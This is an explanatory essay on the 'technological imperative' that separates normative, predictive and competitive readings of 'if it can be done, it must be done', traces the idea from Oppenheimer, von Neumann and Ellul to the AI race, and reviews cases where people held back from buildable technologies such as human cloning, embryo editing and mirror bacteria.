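# The technological imperative and whether competition forces AI development

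## What does the technological imperative claim?

The technological imperative is the idea that people must do whatever is technically possible, often expressed as the slogan "if something can be done, it must be done". The media theorist Marshall McLuhan and the philosopher George Grant began to criticize the slogan in the 1960s, according to McLuhan's New Sciences' *If it can be done, it must be done* (2019). The idea now recurs in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where some developers say that the technology is coming whatever they do, or that a rival will have it first if they wait.

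In September 2026 the heads of several competing AI companies called within days of each other for slower development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, attributed their preference for slowing down over stopping to a "collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that if people can invent the technology, somebody eventually will. Martin argued that an indefinite pause looks impractical to anyone who holds this belief, which he did not endorse.

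Martin discusses frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. He names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on AI safety, also uses the term "frontier". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Unlike the ordinary meaning of "frontier", this threshold doesn't change as the best models improve.

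Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the leading companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers.

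Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. People differ over how much of that research AI must do for the term to apply. Martin uses it for models that build their successors without relying on human adjustments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Under this looser definition, he reports that it had already started.

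### Three readings of "must"

The slogan's verb is ambiguous. In *Technological or Media Determinism*, Chandler (1995) distinguished three readings: because a technology makes an action possible, people ought to take it, must take it as an operational requirement, or inevitably will take it in time. Similar claims appear in the debate about AI, and one example is enough to tell them apart. Suppose a company has the method, chips and money to train a model much more capable than any that now exists, but has not begun.

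On the normative reading, people ought to build what they can build. The company therefore ought to train the model.

The predictive reading is that someone will eventually build anything people can build, regardless of what anyone decides. It implies that any AI model people can build will exist one day, but it doesn't specify which company will train it or when.

On the competitive reading, if a rival builds a technology, anyone who does not want to lose to that rival must build it too. For example, a company that does not want to come second must train a model if another company is going to. This is narrower than Chandler's operational requirement, which could also come from inside a technical system, as when the owner of a production line installs a faster machine and then has to replace the slower ones around it.

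Writers often make all of these claims at once. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, argue that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely will inevitably arrive, that a nation which declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind, and that full automation is desirable. They grant that a reader could accept that full automation is inevitable and still want to delay it, so they argue separately that it is desirable, citing medical cures and material abundance.

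They are right to think they need the extra argument, because predicting that something will happen doesn't show that anyone ought to do it. Someone will commit fraud next year, though no one ought to. Nor does a duty to do something show that it will be done. Perhaps someone ought to develop a cheap drug for a disease of the very poor, but no one ever does because there are no paying customers.

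The competitive reading is just as separate from the prediction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", yet he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. He can hold both views because he thinks regulation shapes the incentives. Each company may face real pressure while the outcome remains open. A prediction can also be true without competitive pressure. For example, someone will probably build a tower taller than today's tallest, but cities that don't build one will be no worse off.

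The need to keep up also doesn't determine what a company ought to do. Even if training the model is the only way to stay ahead, staying ahead may not be worth the danger to everyone else.

The predictive reading is also weaker than it sounds because it includes no date for the technology's arrival. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, but they concede that barriers can delay its arrival. A fatalist can therefore support pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. According to Martin, the hope is to slow development enough for people to get the safeguards right in time. Years of delay may matter a great deal to the people living through them, even if the technology eventually arrives.

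### "Can implies ought" and "ought implies can"

The best-known formula for the normative reading is "'can' implies 'ought'", from the subtitle of the planner Hasan Ozbekhan's *The triumph of technology* (1967). It reverses "ought implies can", a principle philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant. That principle means nobody has a duty to do the impossible, while the reversed formula means people ought to do whatever they are able to do.

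Taken literally, the reversed formula leads to conflicting duties. The company in the example can train its model this year, and it can also choose not to. If being able to do something created a duty to do it, the company would have a duty to train the model and a duty not to. No one can do both, and Kant's principle rules out a duty to do the impossible. A defender could reply that "can" refers only to feats of engineering, so refraining does not count. But the defender then has to explain why people have a duty to build what they can and no matching duty to refrain, and the explanation will have to appeal to something valuable, such as the cures and the abundance in the Mechanize essay. That value would then be the reason to build, and the fact that building is technically possible would add nothing to it.

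Combined with Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", the predictive reading can serve as a moral excuse. If nobody can prevent a technology, nobody has a duty to prevent it. In a reply to Barnett and colleagues, the Cosmos Institute accuses them of using inevitability to argue that people are not at fault for speeding up technologies with bad effects. Whether or not the accusation is fair to their essay, that argument would be weak, because a company that cannot keep a kind of model out of the world can still choose not to train one. The essay itself leaves builders a choice between hastening the change and waiting for others to bring it about. Excusing the builder requires a further moral claim, the replaceability argument, which holds that doing something harmful is excusable, or even right, because someone else would otherwise do it.

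### A "must" with an "if" in it

On the competitive reading, "must" has a weaker sense, as in "a traveler must leave by six to catch the train." Whether that is true depends on the timetable, and it applies only to someone who wants to catch that train. Kant called a command that applies only to people with a particular aim a hypothetical imperative.

"The company must train the model" works in the same way, with the words "if it wants to stay ahead" left out. The "must" no longer applies if the company gives up that aim or finds that it can achieve it without training the model. A company without rivals cannot fall behind them. A university laboratory that studies other people's models may have some rivals, but it does not need to own the most capable system to do its work. A frontier developer with investors to satisfy has less freedom, but its aim could be to stay solvent, to lead the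 market or to influence how the industry behaves, and these aims do not all require the same speed.

The condition may also concern what the other side does. Martin says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. If that is accurate, the "must" would weaken once they had that assurance.

Public statements tend to drop the "if", or to mix the conditional reading with the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first claim is a prediction and the second is a value judgment, so he could be right about one and wrong about the other. One of his reasons is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This states a competitive aim as a duty, but it doesn't establish how fast development must go to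 achieve that aim.

### How the imperative differs from technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. It only partly overlaps with the technological imperative, but Chandler notes that some critics treat the two as the same because they use "technological determinism" to mean just the belief that technical developments are inevitable.

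The predictive reading resembles the first half of determinism but does not address the second. The two can be held separately. A historian might hold that the printing press remade Europe, yet think that Europe could easily have gone without it for another few centuries. The competitive reading is further from determinism because it attributes the pressure to relations between people: who their rivals are, what they want and how far they trust each other. If those relations change, the pressure can change while the technology stays the same. A determinist can also reject the normative reading outright. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, for example, thought that technique had become autonomous, and wrote with dismay that it reduced the human being to a slug in a slot machine.

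Determinism can matter even if it is false. Chandler reports the worry that people who believe they cannot control technology will not try to steer it, which helps make the belief true. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make a similar point in a remark that opens Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). They say that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. This is more a plausible mechanism than a measured effect. But it does mean that when the people who decide whether to build AI make forecasts about it, they are also partly stating what they intend.

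### The competition argument

The competitive reading carries most of the weight when companies and governments explain why they cannot hold back. Written out in full, the argument for it has four premises:

- P1: Several parties can build the technology.
- P2: Some rival will build it whatever we do.
- P3: Falling behind that rival is worse for us than the danger we add by hurrying.
- P4: Nobody could check and enforce an agreement to hold back in time.

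The conclusion is that we must build the technology, and build it fast enough not to fall behind.

P2 is stricter than the predictive reading because it requires a particular rival and a date near enough to matter. A company has no reason to hurry if all it knows is that somebody will train the model eighty years from now. P3 compares two harms from the standpoint of whoever "we" are. Falling behind may mean lost customers for a company or military weakness for a country. Someone who counted the danger to everybody equally would be making a different comparison. P4 rules out the remaining alternative, in which all the rivals stop together.

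Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) comes close to stating the whole argument in a few paragraphs. He writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, which covers P1 and P2 for companies. He also argues that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop without a meaningful enforcement mechanism. This covers P2 for states, and P4. For P3, he says that democracies need to stay ahead of authoritarian countries and not be subjugated by them, which he sees as in real tension with building carefully. He adds that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, but the argument does not require this claim.

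People can accept much of this and draw a different conclusion. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agree that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world currently lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They see P4 as a description of the present situation, which this work could change.

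It is easy to mistake evidence for one reading for evidence for another. Barnett and colleagues recall that on February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The coincidence supports the predictive reading, since it suggests that the world would have had the telephone without Bell. Bell got the patent, and Gray's loss from coming second bears on the competitive reading. Neither fact shows whether the telephone was a good thing to build. With AI, the prediction has to be tested against the record of what people have built and left unbuilt when they had the means. The competition argument depends on facts about particular rivals, such as how close behind they are, what each would lose by coming second, and whether either side could catch the other cheating on a deal. Whether anyone ought to build the model is a moral question,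 and answering it takes an estimate of the benefits and dangers and a view about who may impose those dangers on whom.

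## Where did the idea come from?

### The bomb

In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, should keep his security clearance. His questioners asked why he had resisted a program to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but gone along with it two years later. He answered that by 1951 the program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said that scientists who see something technically sweet go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works, as had happened with the atomic bomb.

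Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave, himself included, not how they ought to behave. His rule comes closest to the predictive reading, with curiosity and pride in good work as the cause, but it doesn't cover everything people can build. The hydrogen bomb design of 1949 had looked clumsy, and he readily argued against it. Curious scientists also need someone to pay them, and in Oppenheimer's case the government asked for the work. He said elsewhere in the hearing that he would have done anything he "was asked to do" if he had thought it technically feasible.

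A year later the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that technology had outgrown the planet. He wrote that faster machines had seldom shortened the time an undertaking took, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. People had instead used the extra speed to operate over larger areas, and those areas had now reached the size of the earth.

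One of von Neumann's examples was control of the climate. A microscopic layer of colored matter on polar ice would make the ice reflect less sunlight and melt, and he thought this would cost about as much as building a railroad system. He predicted that people would probably intervene in the climate within a few decades, on a scale that was difficult to imagine. Seven decades later, nobody has deliberately intervened on such a scale. He also wrote that what people could do "is no index to what should be done", which rejects the normative reading.

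He nevertheless thought it useless to ban particular technologies. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, and governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. Since harmful techniques can have military uses, anyone who breaks a ban gains an advantage over those who keep it, so the ban would have to hold worldwide. But an authority able to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. This is an early version of P4, the premise about enforcing an agreement. He thought the most important reason was that prohibition went against the whole outlook of the industrial age, and even the recent wars had not disillusioned people enough to accept it.

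These reasons are stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. If secrecy holds for only five years, a permanent ban looks hopeless, but von Neumann conceded that a gain of a few years may be important in military matters. The cultural reason is a forecast about attitudes, which can change. Chandler quotes von Neumann as also writing that technological possibilities are irresistible to man, and notes that von Neumann wrote this with some alarm.

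### Ellul's account of technique

The fullest account of the imperative comes from Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in English in 1964. By technique he meant every method, in any human activity, that people have reached by reasoning and that has "absolute efficiency" for its time. The term covers assembly lines, as well as police filing systems, propaganda campaigns and methods of schooling if people worked them out rationally and chose them for their results. A sociological study from AU Press places him in the tradition of Max Weber, who described how calculation and formal rules spread through modern life. On this view, technique spreads by a kind of social evolution that favors planning and efficiency, without any company or state plotting it.

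Ellul did not think that technology had always driven history. He argued that until the eighteenth century, techniques were few, local and slow to change, and people chose among them for many reasons. Swiss soldiers of the sixteenth century carried a great sword that came in at least nine shapes, partly because smiths and owners enjoyed the variety. A Roman who disliked the empire could become a hermit. He claimed that modern people have lost this freedom because of several features of modern technique.

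Ellul thought that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they have no more choice between them than they have about whether 4 is greater than 3. They just record the result. He called this automatism. He also described "what can be produced must be produced" as a technical axiom of modern society, and as evidence he cited the outrage that followed when a union leader called productivity a social scourge in a recession. Ellul attributed this axiom, the normative reading of the technological imperative, to his contemporaries and did not share it.

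The comparison with numbers is weak because methods differ in cost, safety, reliability and effect on the people who use them, and someone has to decide how much each counts. Ellul saw this difficulty and replied that when managers give up a high-output system for a steadier one, they do so only because the old system has turned out to be less efficient from another point of view. But if "efficient" can mean whatever the managers wanted, the claim that people always pick the most efficient method could never be false.

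Ellul thought automatism also operates between groups. People who keep to traditional or moral methods lose to competitors who use technique, so they have to submit to it to have a chance of winning. Ellul took his examples from politics, war and propaganda. He wrote that only propaganda can answer propaganda, and he quoted Hitler on the need to fight poison gas with poison gas. His book is best known for the view that technology runs itself, but it also argues that competition forces people to adopt technology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe later developed that argument into a theory of selection among rival groups.

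Ellul used the term "self-augmentation" for the way technique grows without decisive help from any one person. He argued that thousands of small improvements by unknown people matter more than a genius, and that when conditions are right, almost anyone who works on a problem will solve it. He pointed out that atomic research in 1939 had reached nearly the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. Techniques also lead to further techniques. The internal-combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible. Kitchen garbage-disposal units polluted rivers, so engineers had to find a way to put oxygen back into the water.

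Ellul condensed this into two laws. The first is that technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible. The second is that it tends to be geometric, because every new technique can combine with those that already exist. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Many of those pairs may be useless, so these counts don't establish a rate of growth. Ellul also applied the laws only to technique as a whole and allowed that any single technique may run into a barrier, so they can't be used to predict whether a particular weapon or machine will ever exist.

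Ellul called technique autonomous, meaning that it is not subject to outside judgment, whether economic, political or moral. Police forces, for example, come to care about whether a method works, not whether it is legal. Governments do regulate technology, but Ellul argued that a government acting from sentiment or theory will achieve little or nothing, while one that acts effectively is using a political technique, so technique still governs the outcome. He could explain away any regulation this way, even when it succeeded, which makes his thesis very hard to test.

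Ellul's best-known illustration is the atomic bomb. He wrote that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available, without distinguishing good from evil. He quoted Jacques Soustelle, a French politician who had recently been the minister responsible for atomic energy: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Soustelle said this in May 1960, three months after France's first nuclear test, so Ellul must have added it to his text after the first edition. Coming from a former minister, the remark sounds like a justification, but Ellul used it as a diagnosis and called it a master phrase for all technical evolution.

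Ellul's own history of the bomb supports a weaker claim. He argued that the bomb had to come before nuclear power because it was the simpler engineering problem. But he granted that the state was the deciding factor in atomic research, that war had turned the research toward a bomb, and that the entire field would have stopped without government money. The necessity he describes therefore begins only after a government has decided to pay. Even then, it does not hold for every country. Canada and Japan have run nuclear power stations for decades without building a bomb, although they could draw on knowledge from the weapons programs.

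Many readers have found the book fatalistic. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* concedes that the book's argument sometimes sinks to "angsty fatalism", and suggests that memories of the world war and fear of a nuclear one may account for some of the gloom. Ellul rejected the charge in a 1964 foreword, calling the book "a call to the sleeper to awake." He said he was describing a probable course of events, which would become inevitable if each person gave up responsibility and thought only of adapting and succeeding. He added that a general war, an act of God, or a growing number of people determined to assert their freedom could upset the forecast.

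Ellul's foreword is in tension with the chapters that follow, where he writes that no power on earth can withstand the pressures of technique. If the foreword is taken as his position, his prediction is conditional, and he held only a qualified version of the predictive reading.

### The critics give it a name

Ozbekhan's formula of 1967, "'can' implies 'ought'", grew out of his work as a planner. Planners are supposed to use feasibility to judge whether they can reach a goal, and he thought it had begun to determine the goals as well. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm took up the point a year later in *The Revolution of Hope*. According to Fromm, technological society follows two principles: people ought to do a thing because it is technically possible, and they ought to aim for maximum efficiency and output. He wrote that anyone who accepts the first must build nuclear weapons even if they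 may destroy everybody, and must travel to the moon even while needs on earth go unmet. He objected that this principle displaces every other value, since people who treat possibility as a sufficient reason to do something no longer have to ask whether it is good for anyone.

A plainer rule, Gabor's law, is named after Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography. Writers usually state it as "what can be made will be made". This is the predictive reading, which doesn't claim that people ought to make whatever they can. Gabor himself wanted people to choose their future deliberately.

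The philosopher Hans Jonas responded to the technological imperative with an ethical one. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he told people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. When humanity's survival is at stake and forecasts conflict, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. Jonas accepted that modern technology has a strong momentum, and he thought this was why ethics had to deal with it.

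Nearly everyone who named the imperative was attacking it, and it is hard to find anybody who defends it in general terms. The slogan is a critic's summary of how other people behave, which limits what it can prove. Soustelle's remark and the anger at the union leader are some evidence that people thought this way. But a government that builds a bomb usually has further reasons, such as fear of an enemy or a wish for prestige. A critic who sees only the result can easily mistake those reasons for a rule that people must build whatever they can.

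### Winner's different imperative

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used the phrase "technological imperative" in a different sense. He wrote that technologies are "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." A car is of little use without factories, repair shops, a fuel supply and highways, so a society that wants to travel by car has to provide them. New techniques can also create shortages. For example, there was no shortage of donor hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them.

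The reasoning is the practical one that people who choose a means to a result must also supply whatever the means requires, and whatever those requirements need in turn. Winner borrows an example from the historian David Landes, in which textile machines created a demand for coal and steam engines. Both the engines and the machines needed iron, which took more coal to make. Moving these goods over long distances then required railroads and steamships, which used still more iron and fuel. Sometimes people supply the requirements first, as when a poor country rearranges its institutions for industries it does not yet have.

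Winner's imperative applies only after someone has adopted a technology, so it doesn't fit any of the three readings. It is close to the operational requirement on Chandler's list and, like the competitive "must", it is conditional. A society must build power plants if it wants to keep running its homes and factories on electricity. Over time people forget the condition. Winner observed that once electricity has become a necessity of life, anyone who questions the need for more plants looks malicious, stupid or mad.

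This is the best supported of the claims that share the name, since anyone can check what a car needs. It also leaves room for choice at the start. Winner invited readers to send him lists of truly voluntary changes in technology, and promised to reply with a list in agreement. He worried that people choose without knowing what they are committing themselves to, and compared having a technology to having a child. He also thought that modern societies prefer not to find out. For example, they could have foreseen and limited the rising noise of cities, but they let innovation drift and called the result progress.

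### Medicine, where rivals matter less

Doctors and patients can feel pressure to use a new technique even when nobody is competing. Ellul wrote that an operation surgeons could not perform before and now can "is not an object of choice. It simply is." In 1968 the American economist Victor Fuchs made the idea more precise. He argued that doctors learn to give the best care that is technically possible, and that the only limit they openly recognize is the state of the art. They therefore keep treating past the point where the extra benefit is worth the extra cost.

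Doctors can feel pressure to use a treatment even without a competitor. A doctor who withholds one has to face the patient and the family, and perhaps a court, while an insurer or the state often pays for going ahead. Rivalry plays some part, since hospitals compete for patients and prestige by buying equipment, but the only hospital in a remote region would probably feel much of the same pressure. Removing competition would therefore not always remove the feeling that people must use the technology they have.

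Medicine is also where the normative reading sounds most reasonable, because doctors have a duty to help. But that duty comes from the patient's need, and it ends where the treatment stops helping. Ellul quotes the American historian and critic Lewis Mumford's remark that the introduction of anesthetics led surgeons to perform superfluous operations.

Ellul's "it simply is" still goes too far. Patients refuse operations every day, and public health services decline to pay for drugs that work but cost too much. In *Is there a technological imperative in health care?* (2002), the philosopher Bjørn Hofmann argued that the pull of technology does not relieve people of responsibility for how they use it, and that greater technical power increases that responsibility.

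### Do people choose the path?

Historians and sociologists of technology have objected to this line of thought, arguing that people and institutions choose among technical paths. Chandler cites the historian Carroll Pursell, who describes tools as commitments to particular ways of doing things and of dividing power. The labor a machine saves an owner may be a worker's job, so calling the machine "efficient" leaves open whose gains count. Pursell adds that many modern needs are inventions of an economy that has to sell its products.

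The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that technical criteria alone rarely settle a design. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed and injured thousands of people in the United States in the first half of the nineteenth century, and builders knew how to make safer ones well before Congress required them in 1852. Both kinds worked, but a political decision made the safer kind standard, and later engineers treated its design as part of the definition of a boiler.

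Nuclear power is a similar case. In 1957 the US Congress capped the amount that the owner of a nuclear plant would have to pay after an accident. Without the cap, according to *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015), insurance would have been prohibitively expensive. The industry therefore depended on a vote that legislators could have cast the other way. The paper uses the case for the opposite purpose, to show how large technologies override public resistance once they are tied to powerful institutions.

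Part of the quarrel comes from the word "determinism", which the political scientist Bruce Bimber found was used for three different claims. The first is that people have come to judge technology by efficiency alone. The second is that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix the course of history, whatever people want. The third is that technologies have unintended consequences. Bimber thought that only the second deserves the name. Much of what Ellul wrote about automatism fits the first, which describes a habit that people could in principle break. His laws of self-augmentation come closer to the second, and Winner's idea of drift mostly concerns the third.

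The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a compromise that he called technological momentum. People can shape a large system, such as an electricity network, fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, investors put money into it, workers build careers on it and governments write rules around it. The system then shapes society more than society shapes it. *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980) reports a contrast between older and newer factories that illustrates the point. In older factories, separate workshops kept stocks between them, so a fault in one group of machines did not spread to the others. In newer ones, material flows continuously through a single line of giant machines, and an interruption anywhere can stop everything. Owners of such a plant cannot easily change one part of it. On Hughes's account, people make the important choices early, when they know least about what they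 are choosing.

A defender of Ellul can accept most of this. Hanks and Hanks grant that individual technologies are contingent. The personal computer industry did not have to grow up around San Jose, and plenty of products fail. They take Ellul's claim to be about the larger tendency, in which people justify each new development in the name of efficiency and find it harder to withdraw with every step. The claim does not require anything mysterious. Chandler cites the computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz, who says that calling technology autonomous only means that mechanization has laid a foundation for further development along certain lines, partly because people now treat almost every need or conflict as a technical problem.

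The reply saves the thesis by making it less specific. A general tendency toward more technique doesn't show that a particular machine must exist or that a particular company must build it, and it leaves open what drives the tendency. Hanks and Hanks take Japan's history with firearms as a sign that retreats from technology do not last. Japan's rulers suppressed firearms to protect the samurai order while the country was isolated, then resumed production in the nineteenth century when foreign powers seemed to threaten it. But by Hanks and Hanks's own account, Japan managed without guns until it had armed rivals to fear, which is better evidence for the pressure of competition than for a logic inside technology itself.

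## Does everything that can be built get built?

At US Senate subcommittee hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often described the technology's development as unavoidable. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal shared this belief and therefore argued that attempts to pause AI or curb its spread were unfeasible. The belief makes a legislator's job easier by removing the need to weigh the case for stopping AI. In *Is AI dominance inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits advises readers to notice who calls AI inevitable, because AI companies make money from its adoption. Their financial interest is a reason to check the prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction false.

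Gabor's law, "what can be made will be made", is false if taken literally. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads. People could build one, but there is no pressure on anyone to do it. Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". The law can therefore be taken seriously only if it refers to useful technologies, and then their usefulness explains much of why they get built. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) puts Gabor's law first among the reasons companies keep working toward AGI. The other reasons it gives are scientific progress, profit and the fear of a less scrupulous competitor, which would explain the work without any law.

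### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the prediction most carefully in *The Future of Humanity*, where he called it the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible if physical laws and the available materials allow it, even if nobody yet knows how to build it.

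The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. Crossing the Atlantic in three hours is a capability, and a supersonic airliner is one way to get it. If everyone gave up on such airliners and a rocket did the same job two centuries later, the conjecture would still hold. Bostrom argues that neglecting a line of research only postpones its results. Work in other fields may open an indirect route, or better instruments and theory may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. If he is right, restraint gets harder with time, because a project that only a government can afford today may one day be within reach of small laboratories, and every one of them would have to refrain.

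Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology within their power, for example because of permanent restraint, even though research continued in other fields. A catastrophe that ended all research would not refute the conjecture, which applies only if research continues.

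*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) contrasts Bostrom, who thinks a radical transformation by technology is likely, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks it is certain. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he argues that a steeper successor replaces each one, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. The historian Henry Adams had reasoned similarly from the growth of coal mining, and in 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would approach infinity by 2025. Progress in 2025 was fast, but his prediction was wrong. Like Ellul's laws, such curves describe technology as a whole and can't be used to predict whether any one machine will be built.

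Like other versions of the predictive reading, the conjecture has no deadline, so no list of abandoned projects can refute it. But the claim the senators heard was about the near future, and the historical record is relevant to that.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Grace lists technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other valuable work stalls for no strong reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans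 in 1930 alone. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

Her colleagues have looked for harder cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three such cases that it has investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. It also lists eleven cases that the group considers plausible but has not checked, including fracking, airships and recreational drugs.

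Challenge trials might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Yet the first challenge trial for a COVID-19 vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way. The ethics boards that review medical research get blamed if they approve a trial that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. They still allow some challenge trials, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

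Nuclear power is also a partial case, because countries made different choices about it. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France kept building. In the early years, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a steady percentage. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter rules reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. Restraint can therefore reinforce itself, because a technology that people rarely use improves slowly, and its poor performance becomes a reason to keep avoiding it.

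AI Impacts acknowledges that its evidence has a serious weakness, because it isn't clear who had a strong incentive to develop these technologies. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that value. Much of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power is better public health, which a power company can't charge for. Forgoing a benefit that would have gone to other people takes little restraint. These cases count against the idea that people develop whatever is valuable to humanity, but they are weaker evidence that people would hold back from a technology that would make its owner rich.

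In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected a broader set of technologies, which governments and inventors dropped for any reason. Investors neglected mechanized sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The Soviet Union canceled an early national computer network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on spreading radioactive dust as a weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think".

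Maas grants that in some of these cases the technology looked too expensive or unlikely to work, and that in others officials were quarreling with each other. These reasons don't affect whether a case counts against the prediction, because the technology went unbuilt either way. They do matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to repeat the result, because nobody can plan on something like a rumor about Parliament.

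These collections also group very different outcomes under "restraint". People may never build a technology, build it late, build it but hardly use it, or build it in secret while denying it. Only technologies that nobody ever builds contradict the predictive reading outright.

### Cloned people, edited babies and mirror bacteria

Human cloning is the best candidate for something people could probably do but have not done. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. These results suggest that human cloning is feasible, yet thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but there is also little demand for it. A clone is a baby who has to grow up like any other, and most people who want a child have easier ways to have one.

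Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit, has a stronger medical case, and restraint has already failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No wave of imitators followed. In 2025, however, at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work toward editing embryos to prevent disease. US law still kept regulators from approving a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

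Grace finds this case notable because countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though genetic improvement would make them more competitive. That advantage is uncertain and would arrive slowly. A government that edited embryos today would wait at least twenty years for them to become adults, and couples can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos instead of editing them. If editing became safe and clearly useful, countries would be more tempted than they have been so far. For now, they have delayed its use, with one known breach.

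Restraint came at the earliest stage with mirror bacteria, before anyone could make one. The molecules of life have a handedness. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They thought it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create one. They judged that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away.

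Some of the people who gave the warning, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward mirror cells and stopped. Scientists met in Paris and elsewhere during 2025 to discuss where to set limits, since mirror-image molecules that are not alive may make useful drugs. Some chemists objected that the danger was speculative and that broad limits would delay harmless work. Conditions for restraint were close to ideal, because only a few laboratories had the skills, nobody was selling a product, and the researchers who would have gained the prestige were among those asking for a halt. Two years is too short to tell whether the restraint will last.

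### Sunlight, Concorde and guns

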